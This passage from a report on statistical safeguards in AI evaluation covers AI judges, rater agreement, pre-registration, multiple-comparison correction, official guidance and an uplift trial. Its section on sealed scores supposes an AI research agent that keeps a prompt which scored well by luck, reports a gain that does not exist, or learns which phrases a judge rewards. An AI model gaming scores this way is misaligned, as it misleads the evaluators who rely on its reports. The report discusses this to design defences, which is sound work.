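On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some choice of prompt. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror et al., 2026) extended the idea to data in which different people rate different items. A model passes if replacing one human score per item with the model's raises disagreement by no more than about 10%. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best of five prompting techniques. Some of that increase may be luck, since each model had several chances to pass.

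The institute's judge could pass such a test and still produce the false difference. It is wrong on 8.8% of responses overall, so if each human rater were wrong on a random 10%, the judge would match the other raters slightly better than a typical rater does. But its errors would fall more heavily on the new version, while the raters' errors would affect both versions equally.

Baumann and colleagues compared the test of Calderon and colleagues with their own results on five tasks. On most of them, models that resembled individual raters more closely led to fewer wrong conclusions, but a model that passed the test could still lead to a wrong conclusion. The test is therefore useful for choosing a judge, but the institute would still have to correct the judge's scores before comparing versions.

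### When the human scores are wrong too

All of these methods treat human scores as the standard. Arawjo warns that those scores must be trustworthy, especially when there are few of them.

Suppose the institute is measuring unsupported claims, and its raters don't have time to look up sources. They catch 90% of unsupported claims without a citation but only 30% of those with one, because a citation looks like support. Both versions make an unsupported claim in 20% of responses. The old version attaches a citation to 20% of these claims, and the new version to 60%. The raters will find unsupported claims in 15.6% of the old version's responses and 10.8% of the new version's.

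If all the raters use the same shortcut, their kappa may be close to 1, and adding more raters would not help. Prediction-powered inference would even make a correct result wrong. If an AI judge opened every source and correctly reported 20% for both versions, it would appear biased, and the method would change its rates to 15.6% and 10.8%.

The institute can check for this problem by giving its raters responses with known faults. If it inserted 100 unsupported claims with citations and 100 without, the raters would catch about 30 of the cited claims and 90 of the uncited ones. It could also pay specialists to trace every source in a small random sample from each version, and use their findings as the standard instead of the raters' scores.

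Deception is harder to check in this way. A false statement is deceptive only if the model had information indicating it was false, and a transcript may not show what information the model had. The institute could use scenarios that give the model the true answer before a user asks for it. Raters could then compare the reply with information the model certainly had, but the result would apply only to deception about information supplied in the scenario.

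## The safeguards in official guidance and in complete studies

Official documents on AI evaluation tend to name the qualities a good result should have and leave evaluators to choose the safeguards. The closest thing to a requirement is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments for companies that build large AI models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. *Best Practice*, a guide from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reports that the Code has an appendix on safety and security that requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

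An evaluation has *internal validity* if its result is true of the models and conditions it tested, and *external validity* if the result also holds in real use. It is *reproducible* if other people can repeat it and get the same result. A false finding is a failure of internal validity, so a company could offer a registered plan, corrected tests or blinded raters as evidence that its evaluation is internally valid. Reproducibility protects less well against false findings, because a biased judge will produce the same false difference every time.

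*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (Paskov, Byun and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, organises its advice around the same three qualities. The Network refers evaluators to it for *uplift studies*, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than with existing tools such as internet search.

### Advice from government institutes

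The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. At a meeting in San Diego in 2025, they agreed that evaluators should set their objectives beforehand, check the quality of their results and report uncertainty, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Network completed *Best Practice*, its first guidance document, in July 2026, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced. The table compares these two texts with AISI's earlier account of its own methods.

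| Document | Pre-registration | Multiple-comparison correction | Blinding of raters | Inter-rater reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego consensus | Only objectives set beforehand | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| *Best Practice* | In the glossary | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Optional, for AI judges |
| AISI's own methods | Internal approval of plans | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI judges calibrated against experts |

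The glossary of *Best Practice* says pre-registration is "considered best practice" for AI evaluations. In its description, evaluators write, review and approve their experiments and draft reports before they start work on the model. The definition does not require a time stamp or a registry, so the institute could satisfy it with a plan that no outsider sees.

The advice on AI judges is firmer. It recommends that evaluators check a judge's scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also gives them the option to use several judges, calculate agreement between them and correct the scores with prediction-powered inference. That optional correction matters more than the recommended check, because Arawjo's simulations showed that a judge can agree closely with people and still create a false difference.

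The guide's omission of multiple comparisons is harder to defend, because evaluators who follow it will often compare several models on several benchmarks. Comparing three models pairwise on six benchmarks already requires 18 tests.

*Best Practice* is most detailed on capability elicitation. The Network advises evaluators to divide a benchmark into three parts: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result. It calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also advises evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded.

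Splitting the benchmark makes the final result less precise. If a benchmark has 200 questions and the evaluators keep 50 for the final result, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for the full set. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark doesn't need as large a share for tuning. If the benchmark is small, evaluators might do better to write new questions.

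The guide mainly covers automated tests of what models can do. It excludes uplift studies, the interpretation of results, and *propensity evaluations*, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The institute's comparison of sycophancy is a propensity evaluation, so even a final and widely accepted guide would not directly cover it.

### AISI's version of pre-registration

The Network's definition of pre-registration closely follows the wording of AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates February 2025. AISI often receives a model shortly before its release, so it designs its tests in advance. Research directors and outside advisers can then review the plan without delaying the work.

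AISI's plan covers the risk under study, the tasks, the scoring, the analysis and the form of the expected headline claims. It includes rules for elicitation, but not the final prompts, settings or tools, because staff tune these after they get access to the model. AISI uses separate tasks for elicitation and testing to keep this tuning from inflating the results.

When a plan is approved before AISI has access to a model, AISI can't have tried the test on that model first. This is an advantage over depositing a plan for a public model, which researchers may already have tested. But AISI describes no public registry, so outsiders can't compare the report with the plan. A time-stamped deposit, as in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, would allow that comparison, even if AISI released the plan only after the test.

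AISI also tests in tiers. Automated tests come first and take a few days. Surprising or worrying results lead to manual work, then to expert testing that can last several weeks. This resembles the screen-and-retest design described earlier, although AISI's later tiers use different and more demanding methods. A danger that the first tier misses may never reach the second, and AISI lists such false negatives among its open questions.

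### American drafts and an auditing proposal

NIST has published several drafts on AI evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's voluntary practices cover setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. In July, the Network's guide still cited the draft version.

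Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's practices in detail, including one on statistical analysis and uncertainty and another on qualified claims. The draft separates random variation in a model's answers to the same question from variation in its score due to the sample of questions. It also warns that prompt format can introduce variation that the analysis doesn't capture. These points help evaluators calculate a valid p-value or interval.

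The Princeton researchers want NIST to give more attention to reliability, meaning how dependably an AI agent performs. This differs from the reliability of raters, but scoring errors can distort measurements of it. Some answer keys were wrong on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, so an agent that was confident in a correct answer could look overconfident. When the researchers removed the items with known errors, almost every agent's predictability score improved.

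Two later NIST drafts cover other kinds of evaluation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for tailoring assessments to an organisation's needs. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI means superintelligence, covers uplift studies and opened for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February. NIST's report on statistical models, AI 800-3, is finished, but it demonstrates methods and does not set rules.

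The most ambitious proposal comes from outside government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors with access to AI companies' confidential information. These auditors would follow a standard process, choose their own measures, protect their criteria against gaming and, wherever feasible, use reproducible procedures.

Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Such shopping is a form of the multiple-comparisons problem. If each auditor had a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, and the auditors' errors were independent, a company that hired five and published the best report would have a 41% chance of getting an approval.

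The proposal lets auditors adjust the scope of their work as problems emerge. This makes sense when searching for hidden dangers, but it weakens any claim that a finding of no problems came from a test fixed in advance. Auditors could report the registered tests separately from the later investigations. The public might see only a redacted version, so boards or regulators with the full report would have to check it against the plan.

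### How common statistical tests are

Guidance matters less if evaluators don't do the underlying statistics. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only about 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Correcting for multiple comparisons requires such methods, so at most about 71 of the 445 papers can have done it.

The figure does not measure the share of false findings. Many of these papers introduce a new benchmark without testing a particular hypothesis, and a gap of 40 points on 1,000 questions is convincing without a statistical test. The problem is in rankings where neighbouring models differ by a point or two, like those Chandrahas reanalysed.

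### A null result in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most careful uplift studies. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with AI models or with only the internet. They registered the trial and blinded the investigators to the group assignments, though the participants necessarily knew whether they had AI. Rater agreement was less of a concern than in a study of sycophancy, because judging whether someone completed a laboratory task leaves less room for opinion.

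The main outcome was completing the whole sequence of core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%) (p = 0.759).

This result doesn't rule out that AI helps. From these counts, a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI on the completion rate runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7, which would have doubled the rate.

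The trial had so little power because almost everybody failed. Statisticians call this a *floor effect*, which occurs when a task is so hard that the outcome hardly distinguishes between the groups. Only 6.6% of the people without AI completed the work, so with groups of this size, the rate with AI would have had to reach about 22%, more than three times as high, for a power of 0.8. If 40% of the people without AI had completed it, the same trial could have detected a rise to about 62% with the same power.

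Registration stopped the researchers from replacing the main outcome with an easier one, though it could not make that outcome more informative. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). That p-value is above the uncorrected threshold of 0.05, and a Bonferroni correction for five tasks would lower the threshold to 0.01. The AI group's lead on four tasks is also weak evidence, because if AI made no difference and the tasks were independent, one group or the other would lead on at least four of the five 37.5% of the time.

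After seeing the data, the researchers also combined the tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A further analysis of intermediate steps suggested, with probabilities of 81% to 96%, that people with AI tended to get further through the tasks. These analyses are exploratory, but they suggest a better main outcome for the next trial, such as the number of steps each person completes. The researchers could first run a pilot to check that the tasks are neither too hard nor too easy.

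The trial is therefore evidence only that AI models from mid-2025 did not produce a very large increase in the share of novices who completed this work. A moderate benefit remains possible, and the result provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### One significant result among twenty tests

A prospective randomised study in 2026 examined how the way a theory is written affects AI's translation of it into a program. The plan contained 20 registered tests, so the Bonferroni threshold was 0.05/20, or 0.0025. One test met this threshold, but the author warned against taking the result as evidence of a large effect.

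With 20 tests at a threshold of 0.0025, the probability of even one false positive in the family is at most 5%, so the one success is unlikely to be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about one success in 20. The 5% limit depends on the registered family, because if the author had run 100 tests and counted only 20 of them, the probability could have been as high as 25%.

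The warning is sound because a p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the precision of its measurement. A very small effect can pass the strictest threshold if the sample is large enough. Strict thresholds also exaggerate the effects that pass them, because an effect is more likely to pass when chance has made it look bigger.

Suppose the institute's new version really reduces sycophancy by 4.8 percentage points, and the institute tests 20 behaviours at a threshold of 0.0025 with 1,000 responses per version. In the 41% of such studies that detect the fall, the measured fall will average about 6.4 points, a third more than the true figure. Correction makes a declared effect more likely to be real but its published size less accurate. Measuring the fall again on new responses would give a fairer estimate.

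The other 19 tests don't show that the remaining differences are zero; showing that would require equivalence tests. Blinding and inter-rater agreement matter in such a study if people or AI judges decide whether a program is faithful to the theory, since they might favour the writing style they expect to work. If software checks the programs against known answers, the choice of those answers matters more.

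### Sealed scores for AI research agents

An AI agent can propose and test hypotheses much faster than a person, so the number of tests can grow without limit. The Discovery Certification Protocol of September 2026 uses sealed scores and an error budget allocated beforehand to address claims made by such agents.

In capability elicitation, for example, an agent that saw its score on the same test questions after every try could keep a prompt that scored highest by luck and report a gain that doesn't exist. Sealing the scores makes the agent choose a prompt using other data, so luck on the test questions can't influence the choice.

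The budget has to be divided before the agent sees the p-values, for a similar reason. The institute could let an agent submit ten claims and assign 0.02 of a total budget of 0.05 to the most important one, leaving 0.0033 for each of the others. If the agent could divide the budget afterwards, it could assign all 0.05 to the claim with the smallest p-value. With ten independent claims and no real effects, it would then get a false positive 40% of the time instead of at most 5%.

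Neither device tests whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Sealed scores from the judge that scored padding as flattery would still show a false difference between the versions. An agent may make the error worse if it learns during development which phrases the judge rewards. A certificate for such a claim therefore needs human scores on a random sample, from raters who don't know which items support the claim.

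### How the safeguards depend on one another

A reliability gate can change the number of tests, and with it the Bonferroni threshold. In the comparison of helper-4.2 with helper-4.3, the p-value for unsupported claims was 0.011, just above the threshold of 0.01 for five tests. If the raters can't agree on deception and the institute drops it, four tests remain, the threshold rises to 0.0125, and the result becomes significant.

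Dropping an unreliable measure is defensible, but a team that already knew the p-values could drop one to make another result significant. The plan therefore needs a rule for measures that prove unreliable. The institute could still divide the significance threshold by five, which is always safe. Or it could divide by the number of behaviours that remain, provided that it decides which behaviours pass the reliability check before anyone links the scores to the versions.

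Blinding complicates the gate in turn. The institute needs to know whether its judge agrees with people equally well on both versions, but calculating this requires the version labels. The person who holds the key can do the calculation and tell the analysts only whether each behaviour passed. The full order would be:

1. The institute registers the five tests, the correction, the required agreement and the rule for failure.
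2. It collects the responses, and the raters score them without knowing the versions.
3. The key-holder checks agreement, overall and for each version, and announces which behaviours passed.
4. The analysts fix any remaining faults using shuffled labels, then freeze their script.
5. The key-holder supplies the true labels, and the script runs the corrected tests once.
6. The institute reports every registered test, every round of the gate and every measure it dropped.

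The safeguards also draw on the same limited data. With 200 human scores per version and prediction-powered inference, the institute had a power of only about a third to detect a fall from 20% to 15.2%. Adding a Bonferroni correction for five behaviours would protect against false positives but reduce the power to about 15%, so the institute would probably miss the improvement.

A sample size calculated for an ordinary test is therefore too small, and the institute should plan for both the corrected threshold and the judge's errors. If the judge scored 5,000 responses per version, people would have to score about 1,000 of them for a power of 0.8 across five equally important behaviours. If the institute registered sycophancy as the only primary outcome and tested it at 0.05, about 640 would be enough, which would reduce the human scoring by more than a third.
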